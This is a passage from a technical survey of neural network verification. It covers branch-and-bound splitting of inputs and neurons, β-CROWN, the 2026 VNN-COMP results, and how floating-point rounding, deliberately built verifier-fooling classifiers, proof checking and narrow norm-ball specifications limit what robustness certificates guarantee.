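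| nn4sys | relaxed clipping | 2,691,750 | 1,194 s |
| nn4sys | complete clipping | 2,141,288 | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest boxes, reducing the number by 79% on ACAS Xu and 96% on lsnc, but it takes longer to process each box. On ACAS Xu, the version with twice as many boxes finished slightly sooner, and on nn4sys complete clipping took 80% longer than no clipping. The number of boxes is therefore a poor measure of running time when the methods do different amounts of work on each box.

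The savings also did little to increase the number of problems solved on these benchmarks, which rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two. The benefit was clearer on harder control problems with a limit of three days each. One was to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable over a large range of states. The verifier ran out of time without clipping and finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping. With complete clipping, it examined 1.1 billion boxes and finished in 22 hours. On a version with a larger range of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

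### Reusing work from earlier searches

Bisection produces many similar verification problems for the same network, and a verifier that starts each one from scratch may repeat work. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save some of the results from verifiers that settle each box by fixing neurons on or off. When such a verifier proves that no input with a certain combination of on and off neurons can violate the property, it records the combination as a conflict.

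A conflict remains valid when the input region shrinks, because the smaller region contains no new inputs. Both halves of a box can therefore reuse the conflicts of the original box. A conflict can become invalid when the region grows. In the example network at radius 1.2, inputs that turn the third neuron on have a margin of 2.6 − 2x, which is at least 0.2, so none of them can change the class. The conflict "third neuron on" is therefore valid at radius 1.2 and at every smaller radius. It is invalid at radius 1.4, where x = 1.4 turns the third neuron on and has a margin of −0.2. A radius search can therefore reuse a conflict only when it moves to a smaller radius.

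Elsaleh and colleagues give the inherited conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false assignments satisfying a logical formula. The solver can detect that the current combination of neuron states contains a known conflict, so the verifier can skip that combination. It can also infer that a neuron must be on or off when the other state would complete a conflict. The researchers added the method to Marabou and tested it on radius searches, input bisection and a method for explaining classifications. Reusing conflicts made the verifier up to 1.9 times as fast. This is the best result across the three tasks, so the typical gain for bisection may be smaller.

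A conflict may no longer hold after the network's weights change, so a changed network needs a different approach. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the cuts from the old proof and checks the final boxes again on the new network. This works well after small changes, such as rounding the weights to save memory, because boxes that were small enough for the old network are often small enough for the new one. In the example network, the verifier would begin with the three certified boxes and solve three programs instead of five.

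Reusing the final boxes alone can save at most about half of the programs, since a tree with n final boxes has only n − 1 other boxes. Ugare and colleagues therefore also remove cuts that barely improved the bounds and favour the kinds of cuts that worked well before. On updated ACAS Xu networks, their tool IVAN was on average 3.8 times as fast as a verifier that restarted from the full input box.

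## Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Input bisection makes the triangles smaller only indirectly, and on an image each cut barely changes them. Neuron splitting removes a triangle altogether. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z and output h and creates two problems:

- off: add z ≤ 0 and set h = 0;
- on: add z ≥ 0 and set h = z.

The split neuron's ReLU is linear in both problems, so neither needs a triangle relaxation for it. As with input cuts, the smaller of the two relaxed minima is a lower bound on the output margin over the whole region. If either problem is still inconclusive, the verifier splits another neuron there.

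### One split on the example network

At radius 1.2, all three neurons of the example network are unstable. The relaxed minimum is −0.675 and the true one is 0.1. The verifier can start with any of the three neurons:

| Neuron split | Minimum with the neuron off | Minimum with the neuron on | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| second | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| third | −0.173 | 0.2 | −0.173 |

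Splitting the second neuron certifies the radius with three programs, whereas bisection needed five. When this neuron is off, x lies between −1.2 and 0.5. The upper line of the first neuron's triangle meets the ReLU at x = 0.5, where the margin is smallest, so the minimum is exact. When the second neuron is on, so is the first, and the smallest relaxed margin at each x rises linearly from 0.1 at x = 0.5 to 0.2 at x = 1.2. At any other radius ε between 1 and 1.3, only the right end of that line changes, to 2.6 − 2ε, which is still positive, so one split certifies every radius below the noise margin.

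The second neuron's own triangle causes no error, so the split helps only because it narrows the bounds on the other two neurons. If the verifier adds the new constraints but keeps the old bounds, the relaxed minimum stays at −0.675 in both cases.

### Why the search ends

Each split fixes one neuron, so a network with n unstable neurons leads to at most 2^n final cases. Once every neuron in a case is fixed, the linear program either describes a single linear region exactly or is infeasible. Neuron splitting is therefore complete for ReLU networks without the tolerance that bisection needs. For example, a neuron that switches along the line x₁ = x₂ stays unstable even in small squares on the diagonal, but splitting the neuron once makes it stable in both cases.

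The guarantee gives little indication of the running time. With 20 unstable neurons, the full tree has about 2 million linear programs. The MNIST network that the mixed-integer program settled in 3.5 seconds per image has an average of 121 unstable neurons, which gives up to 2.7 × 10^36 final cases. The search can end much sooner, because many cases pass after a few splits and each split can make other neurons stable.

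The argument fails for sigmoid and tanh. Splitting a sigmoid neuron at zero separates the part that bends upwards from the part that bends downwards, but both parts are still curved. For z between 0 and 4, the chord lies up to 0.14 below the curve. Cutting the range again reduces the error, since the chord is off by at most about 0.012w² on an interval of width w. No finite number of cuts makes the error zero, so such a search can be complete only up to a tolerance.

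### What the 2021 survey means by "input bisection"

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, a verifier that splits the range of a neuron's pre-activation, the number that enters the neuron, at zero. The survey by Shafique and colleagues cites this paper as reference 172 and describes its approach for ReLU networks as "input bisection for selected network nodes". "Input" here means the pre-activation, not the network's input region, and "bisection" is loose because zero is rarely the middle of that range.

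Wang and colleagues distinguish splitting neurons from "bisection of input features", their term for the method of their earlier verifier, ReluVal. Their later verifier, Neurify, first bounds the network with two parallel lines per unstable neuron, much as Fast-Lin does. If the bound is inconclusive, Neurify splits the unstable neuron with the largest influence on the output, measured by a gradient, and passes both cases to a linear programming solver. It checks counterexamples in the same way as input bisection and, if one is false, splits another neuron.

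### When a neuron split is also a cut of the input region

Splitting a first-layer neuron cuts the input box along the flat surface where the neuron switches, which is the cut that Anderson and colleagues consider. If only one of the neuron's weights is non-zero, this surface is parallel to the sides of the box, and the split is an ordinary input cut at the switching point instead of the midpoint. This is why all three splits of the example network are also cuts of its input interval, at 0, 0.5 and 1.

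In deeper layers, the surface on which a neuron switches can bend, and one side of it can fall into separate pieces. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation

z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 = |x| − 0.5.

This neuron is on when x is below −0.5 or above 0.5, but the linear program for the "on" case cannot exclude the inputs in between. At x = 0, the triangles let both first-layer neurons output 0.5, so z can be 0.5, although its true value is −0.5. The verifier therefore has to split a first-layer neuron as well. Once x ≥ 0, both first-layer neurons are stable, and the constraint z ≥ 0 becomes x ≥ 0.5.

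Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that an input cut can tighten the bounds in every layer, while a neuron split may not tighten those in the layers before the neuron. An input cut also never creates an infeasible case. But a large network has many more unstable neurons than inputs, so a verifier that cuts only inputs leaves most of the available splits unused.

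### Choosing the neuron

In the example network, Neurify's gradient rule would favour the third neuron, which has the largest weight, but splitting that neuron gives the weakest of the three bounds.

Bunel and colleagues instead estimate how much each split would improve the bound, in a method they call BaBSR. They start from Wong and Kolter's fast bound, which carries a coefficient back to every neuron. Let c be the coefficient of a neuron's output in the margin and b the neuron's bias. Fixing the neuron has two direct effects on the bound:

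- It removes the error of the upper line, which is |c| · (−ul)/(u − l) if c is negative and zero otherwise.
- It changes the contribution of the bias, by −cbu/(u − l) if the neuron is off and by −cbl/(u − l)·(−1)·(−1) if it is on.

 (The two factors of −1 cancel, which leaves −cbl/(u − l).)

The score is the absolute value of the sum of the first effect and the smaller bias change. One backward pass gives the scores of all neurons.

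At radius 1.2, the example network's neurons score 0.6, 0.71 and 0.3, so BaBSR picks the second neuron, which is the best choice. This is partly luck, because the estimated effect of that split is −0.71, a loss, and it scores highest only because BaBSR takes the absolute value. The actual gain comes from tighter bounds on the other neurons, which the score doesn't account for.

A later rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), corrects some of these errors. It takes the few neurons that BaBSR ranks highest, computes the bounds that would follow from splitting each of them, and chooses the neuron whose split gives the best bounds.

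### Inputs or neurons

Bunel and colleagues compared splitting neurons with splitting inputs in the same branch-and-bound program. Each run used one processor core and had a time limit of two hours per question, or one hour on the MNIST networks.

| Networks | Inputs | Questions | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 188 | input splitting with estimated gains |
| MNIST, convolutional, 1,226 ReLUs | 784 | 1,200 | BaBSR, except on the hardest questions |
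| MNIST, convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 784 | 1,000 | BaBSR |
| TwinStream (synthetic) | 5 to 25 | 81 | mixed-integer program |

On ACAS Xu, the best method estimated the gain from cutting each input and settled 98.4% of the questions within one hour each. Reluplex, which splits neurons, settled 79.3% in two hours, though it also used a different and possibly slower linear programming solver. It is fairer to compare two simple rules that both recomputed all bounds with linear programs. Always cutting the longest side of the box and always splitting the first unstable neuron performed almost equally well. The best method's advantage on ACAS Xu therefore came mainly from choosing the input well, and the experiment did not include an equally careful rule for choosing neurons.

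On the MNIST networks, the same input rule did much worse, because before every split it has to bound two halves for each of 784 pixels, or 1,568 boxes. Reluplex, Neurify and the simple neuron rule all split neurons instead, but they settled none of the easy questions in a preliminary test with a limit of 100 seconds. The simple rule spent its time computing tight bounds for every neuron, while BaBSR used rougher bounds and could examine more cases. Neuron splitting therefore did better on images only when both the choice of neuron and the bounds were quick to compute.

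Bisection usually does better when a network has few inputs, but the TwinStream networks are an exception, and both input-splitting methods came last on them. The neurons within each layer of these networks are strongly correlated by design. BaBSR also did badly, because fixing one neuron changes the bounds on all the neurons correlated with it, and the score BaBSR uses to choose which neuron to split ignores this effect.

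Neuron splitting also did better in Neurify's experiments on images. Wang and colleagues gave ReluVal the same relaxation as Neurify, so the two differed mainly in whether they split inputs or neurons. On fully connected MNIST networks, with 600 seconds per image, the improved ReluVal usually timed out at larger radii, and Neurify settled up to 65% more cases. On ACAS Xu, Neurify was on average 20 times as fast as the original ReluVal. But the original ReluVal also used a looser relaxation, so that result does not show that neuron splitting is better with five inputs.

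The number of quantities that can vary independently matters more than the number of pixels. Neurify also checked whether a steering network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs keeps its steering angle within 30 degrees of the original. When each input could change independently by up to 2 units, it proved one of ten images safe and found counterexamples for two. When only the overall brightness could change, by up to 10 units, it proved all ten safe. A brightness change shifts all pixels together, and for this kind of change Neurify bisects the range of the change instead of splitting neurons.

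### Split constraints without a solver

The linear programming solver is the bottleneck in these searches. On the larger MNIST network, Bunel and colleagues needed more than two seconds to solve each linear program, which left time for few splits. CROWN's backward substitution is much faster, but it cannot make full use of a split. It replaces the split neuron with the correct linear piece but still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs on the wrong side of the split.

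Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with multipliers. Take the example network at radius 1 with the second neuron on. Then x is at least 0.5, the first neuron is on, the third is off, and the margin is x − 0.4. Minimising this from −1 to 1 gives −1.4, at an input that violates the split. But x − 0.5 is never negative in this case, so for any β ≥ 0

m(x) ≥ x − 0.4 − β(x − 0.5).

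The smallest value of the right side over the whole box is 0.5β − 0.4 − |1 − β|.

| β | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 (CROWN) | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.4 |

Every row is a valid bound by weak duality, and any β between about 0.94 and 1.19 proves that the margin is positive. The verifier can improve β with a few steps of gradient ascent and stop once the bound is positive. In the other case, with the second neuron off, CROWN's bound is 0.6 − (x + 1)/3, which falls to about −0.07 at x = 1. Adding (x − 0.5)/3 raises it to 0.1, which completes the proof for radius 1.

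In a deeper network, β-CROWN adds one such term for each split neuron as the substitution passes through its layer. It adjusts the multipliers β together with the slopes α of the lower lines. With the best values of both, the bound equals the optimum of the linear program with the same pre-activation bounds. The bound can be tighter than this optimum because β-CROWN can at the same time improve the pre-activation bounds, which the usual linear program keeps fixed.

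The multipliers also reveal impossible cases. If the first neuron is off and the third is on, x must be at most 0 and at least 1. Adding βx for the first constraint and subtracting β(x − 1) for the second raises the bound by β, which can be arbitrarily large. No input can have a margin above every number, so the case contains no inputs. CROWN alone would miss this, and a search based on CROWN would need a solver to remain complete.

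This procedure suits graphics processors because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a processor can carry out for many cases at once. Linear programming solvers are hard to parallelise this way. Wang and colleagues tested the method on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 questions each and a limit of one hour. The first two rows for each network use the same rule for choosing neurons.

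| Network | Method | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Base | β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Base | β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | linear programs, BaBSR | 2,871 s | 813 | 49% |
| Wide | β-CROWN, BaBSR | 118 s | 217,691 | 3% |
| Wide | β-CROWN, FSB | 78 s | 116,913 | 2% |
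| Deep | linear programs, BaBSR | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Deep | β-CROWN, BaBSR | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| Deep | β-CROWN, FSB | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On the Base network, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many branches as the older method in a tenth of the time. The older method's figures come from earlier publications, and it ran on ordinary processors, so part of the gain comes from the hardware. Looking one step ahead with FSB then halved the time.

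Splitting neurons can certify more images than a tighter relaxation, even when the search stops before finishing. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, a semidefinite method certified 43.4% of 200 images and took more than 20 hours per image. PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together, certified 44.5% in 136 seconds per image. β-CROWN, which splits neurons, certified 70.5% in 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no method could certify more than 76.5%. Splitting avoids the limit on relaxing neurons one at a time because that limit applies to a single relaxed program, and splitting solves many.

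### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare complete verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 8 teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and the 2026 ranking lists 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing.

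| Place | Tool | Approach to splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | neurons, including other non-linear functions; mixed-integer programs for smaller networks |
| 2 | vibecheck | branch and bound on a graphics processor |
| 3 | PyRAT | inputs for smaller problems, neurons for larger ReLU networks |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | case splitting with learned conflicts, as in a SAT solver |
| 6 | CORA | inputs and neurons at the same time |
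| 9 | SuperSimple | none |

The winner builds on β-CROWN and also won in 2021. The runner-up is new, and its developers wrote it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT divides the work between the two kinds of split in line with the earlier experiments, while CORA does not choose between them.

SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the question. Konstantin Kaulen entered it as a baseline to show which benchmarks no longer need a sophisticated verifier. It finished ahead of four tools, but the ranking is not a direct comparison of methods, because SuperSimple attempted every benchmark while several tools below it attempted only some, and one of them lost points because of a bug in its counterexamples.

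The 2026 rules are also stricter about rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reports a proof.

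The benchmarks contained 3,618 questions. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The 18 questions about it had an average time limit of 20 minutes, compared with about 100 seconds for each of the 200 questions about CIFAR-100 classifiers. A question may be in the benchmarks even if no tool settled it. The networks in one family have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can still bisect their input region.

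## What a certified noise margin guarantees

A proof of robustness at radius ε shows only that the network gives every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε the same class as the starting input x₀. The starting input, the norm, the radius and the network's weights are all fixed. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, call a certified radius sound if this statement is true for that radius. For the example network and the starting input 0, every radius below 1.3 is sound.

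### Cases outside the statement

A certificate for x₀ with radius ε also gives nearby inputs a certified radius. If x₁ is at distance d < ε from x₀, every input within ε − d of x₁ is within ε of x₀, so x₁ has a certified radius of at least ε − d. In the example network, a certificate for the input 0 with radius 1.29 gives the input 1.2 a radius of 0.09, just under its true noise margin of 0.1. It does not cover the input 1.4, which is more than 1.29 from 0. A second photograph of the same object nearly always lies outside the certified ball around the first, so it needs its own certificate.

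Rotations and shifts are large perturbations in every norm used here. If a white stroke on a black background moves by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1. An MNIST certificate with radius 0.1 doesn't cover this shift. It covers a lighting change that adds 0.05 to every pixel, but not one that adds 0.2.

The statement compares the network's labels with each other, not with the true label. If a network labels a truck "cat", a certificate at that image proves only that the network labels every input in the ball "cat". *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter condition, under which the network must give every input in the region the true label of x₀. A misclassified image then fails immediately. But a person still has to supply the true label, and if it is wrong, the proof is about the wrong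 class.

A certificate also holds only for the weights it was computed for, so a retrained or rounded network needs a new proof.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The proofs in the earlier sections use real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits (53 in the common double precision), so they round the result of almost every operation. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) consider it acceptable for a verification tool to be sound only for an idealised program that calculates with real numbers, if its documentation makes this clear. Based on practice in the aircraft industry, they conclude that methods for safety-critical software should also be sound for floating-point calculations.

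The verifier and the deployed network both make rounding errors. The verifier's linear programming solver also stops when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance, often about one millionth. The minimum the verifier reports can therefore be slightly too high. Because of rounding, the network's output can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. In double precision, 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 is 1, but 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 is 0, because floating-point numbers near 10^17 are 16 apart and adding 1 leaves 10^17 unchanged.

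In an ordinary network, a smallest output margin of 0.1 is much larger than such errors. Close to the noise margin, the smallest output margin is too small to outweigh them. At radius 1.2999999, it is 0.0000002 in the example network, which is less than the solver's tolerance.

### Attacks on certified radii

Jin and colleagues looked for certificates that rounding had made false. They began with linear classifiers, whose ℓ2 noise margin has a closed form. They moved from the input towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values until one changed the class without exceeding that radius.

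For neural networks, they first looked for a perturbation that changed the class, by taking small steps until it did. They then measured the perturbation's length and asked a verifier to certify that length as a radius. A correct verifier always refuses, because a perturbation of that length is already known to change the class.

The computed length of a perturbation may differ from its true length, so Jin and colleagues counted violations in two ways. A violation is weak if the perturbation's computed length is within the radius, and strong if a guaranteed upper bound on its true length is within the radius.

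| Classifier | Source of the radius | Violations, weak sense | Violations, strong sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random weights, up to 100 inputs | formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear, trained on pairs of MNIST digits | formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| One hidden neuron | β-CROWN | 53 of 2,078 images | not tested |
| 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | mixed-integer program | 1,531 of 9,671 images | not tested |
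| 100 hidden neurons, positive weights | mixed-integer program | 5,108 of 8,406 images | not tested |

For the random classifiers, the rate levels off at 50% because rounding raises the computed radius about as often as it lowers it. Individual errors can be tiny. In one MNIST example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation with a computed length of 333.6087764918924 violated the guarantee.

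The neural network verifiers were tested only at radii where an adversarial example had just been found, which is where errors are most likely, so these percentages do not mean that one in six certificates from a mixed-integer program is false. Some of the violations in the weak sense may also come from error in measuring the perturbation, whose true length could be slightly above the radius.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the input in the perturbation ball with the smallest output margin, and randomly changed that input by up to 0.0000002. They used 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran the networks with five implementations of convolution. Of the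 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 gave an adversarial example inside the certified region. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of them.

CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its relaxation gap leaves room for rounding error, because a bound well below the true margin usually stays below it after rounding. A verifier that narrows the gap by splitting leaves less room. The gap also gives no protection against a hostile designer. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified but whose answer changed under all five implementations.

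Zombori and colleagues went further and made the error large. In their network, one neuron adds 10^17, −10^17 and 1 for certain inputs. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, while the solver loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, so the neuron works as a switch that the verifier treats as always off. MIPVerify missed the adversarial examples with all three solvers they tried, for every setting of the network's parameters. Such large weights look suspicious, but spreading them over 20 or 50 layers hid them, and the verifier still failed in nearly every case.

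They then built the switch into an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise report. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 an adversary can always trigger the switch and the true error rate is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch.

This particular attack is easy to defend against. Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight by up to one part in a billion, which left the accuracy at 98.11% but stopped the two huge weights from cancelling. About half the time, the switch then stays off permanently. In a network where the switch still worked, the verifier now found the problem for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks would survive this defence.

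### Rounding outward

Claiming a slightly smaller radius than the computed one does not reliably make the certificate correct, because nothing limits the error in advance. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with enormous inputs and tiny weights whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. That error was tiny relative to the radius, which was above 10^16, but subtracting 0.1 would not have been enough to correct the certificate.

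Outward rounding replaces the guess with a proof. Whenever the computer has to round, it rounds in the direction that makes the claim weaker. Take a linear classifier with three inputs, the starting input (0, 0, 0) and the output margin

m(x) = 0.43 + 0.48x₁ + 0.48x₂ + 0.48x₃.

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, each input satisfies x_i ≥ −0.3. Multiplying the three constraints by 0.48 and adding them gives the dual bound

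m(x) ≥ 0.43 − 3 × (0.48 × 0.3) = −0.002.

This classifier is not robust at radius 0.3. But a computer that keeps two decimal places rounds 0.144 to 0.14, obtains a bound of 0.01, and falsely certifies it. If the computer instead rounds every subtracted amount up, 0.144 becomes 0.15 and the bound is −0.02, so it does not certify the classifier.

| Radius | Exact bound | Rounded to nearest | Rounded outward |
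|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.0412 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.28 | 0.0268 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.29 | 0.0124 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | −0.002 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The outward bound is never above the exact one. It certifies 0.29, and the true noise margin is 0.43/1.44, or about 0.299.

The bound can be kept valid even if the multipliers are inaccurate. Suppose the solver returns 0.47 instead of 0.48 for the first constraint. The sum then leaves 0.01x₁ over, which is at least −0.003 because x₁ is at least −0.3, so also subtracting 0.003 keeps the bound valid. A verifier can therefore let a fast solver find the multipliers in ordinary floating point and account for rounding error only in the final sum. It can also evaluate that sum exactly, since every floating-point number is a fraction, but in a deep network the fractions can become long and slow down the arithmetic. The verifier must also account for rounding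 error in the pre-activation bounds l and u, because a triangle built on a wrong bound may leave out outputs that the neuron produces.

When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of their random linear classifiers with outward rounding, their attack's success rate fell to 0%. They left neural networks for future work.

All this makes the proof correct for the real-valued network, but the deployed network can still differ from it. In the example, suppose two devices that round to two decimal places evaluate the input (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3). The device that multiplies each input separately subtracts 0.14 three times and gets a margin of 0.01. The device that adds the inputs first computes 0.48 × −0.9 = −0.432, rounds it to −0.43, and gets a margin of 0, so its answer changes. Each device's error is at most 0.015. A verifier that requires a bound above 0.015 instead of 0 accounts for both devices'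 errors, but it can then certify perturbations only up to 0.27.

For real networks, such an allowance depends on the software and the chip. Jia and Rinard note that Winograd convolution or a low-precision accelerator would invalidate a guarantee computed for another implementation, and they ask verifier developers to state which implementations their proofs cover. Without that information, even careful rounding in the verifier is not enough, because a designer can build a network whose predicted classes change in one deployment environment although the idealised network is robust.

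Exact mixed-integer solvers exist, but Jia and Rinard doubt that they would be fast enough, and the solvers' results would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes avoids this mismatch between the solver's arithmetic and the network's. If the steps are coarse compared with the possible error, rounding each output to the nearest allowed value removes the error. The user then has to train and verify a quantised network, and in 2020 researchers had studied quantised networks much less than real-valued ones.

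### Proofs for an independent checker

A verifier is a large program, and bugs can make its certificates false even without rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) modified the verifier Marabou to produce a proof as it runs, so that the answer "no counterexample exists" can be checked.

The proof is a tree with the same case splits as the search. Each final case contains a list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector after a classical theorem on linear inequalities. The checker uses them to combine the network's equations into a single equation that no permitted values can satisfy. In a small example from the paper, x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1, and both ReLUs are on. The multipliers combine the equations into

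−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0,

where b₂ is the second neuron's pre-activation and cannot be negative in this case. The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the case is impossible. The checker only has to confirm that the tree leaves out no case and to repeat sums like this one.

Isac and colleagues tried this on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of them, and the checker confirmed every final case for 97 of those. Across all the questions, the check failed for 77 of more than 1.46 million final cases. cvc5, an independent solver with more reliable arithmetic, then settled each of the 77 in under 20 seconds and confirmed Marabou's answers. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. The full slowdown is larger, because the researchers switched off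 the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. The proofs also do not cover Marabou's preprocessing.

The guarantee now depends on the checker being correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a system for programming and theorem proving, together with a machine-checked proof of the theorem that makes the multipliers valid evidence.

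The proofs can still be very large, because the tree can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Short proofs for every robust network would prove that NP = coNP, a famous open problem, and few expect that to be true. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making the proofs smaller. In one of its examples, a bound derived at the start makes all case splits unnecessary.

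### Small norm balls and real threats

Even if the rounding is safe and the checker has accepted the proof, the certificate may not cover the changes that a classifier faces in use. A spammer can rewrite words, and fog, glare or an unusual angle can move a camera image more than 8/255 from the stored one. Norm balls are also a poor definition of a harmless change. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an adversary can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier that distinguishes two images can be robust at that radius on both.

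*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of US Federal Aviation Administration criteria that separates "intent" from "correctness". Intent requires the specified behaviour to match what people want, while correctness requires the system to follow the specification. A robustness certificate is evidence of correctness at one input. A solver cannot determine whether a ball of radius 0.1 was the right thing to specify, because that is a question of intent.

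A sound certificate covers every perturbation in the stated set, whatever attack produces it, so no amount of testing can replace it within that set.

Besides a small norm ball, that set can be a region that an engineer cares about, such as the brightness changes in Neurify's steering test or the flight situations in the ACAS Xu properties. For images, the objection to norm balls is largely right. They are used mainly because they are easy to write as linear inequalities, and a certificate for one should count only as protection against faint noise.
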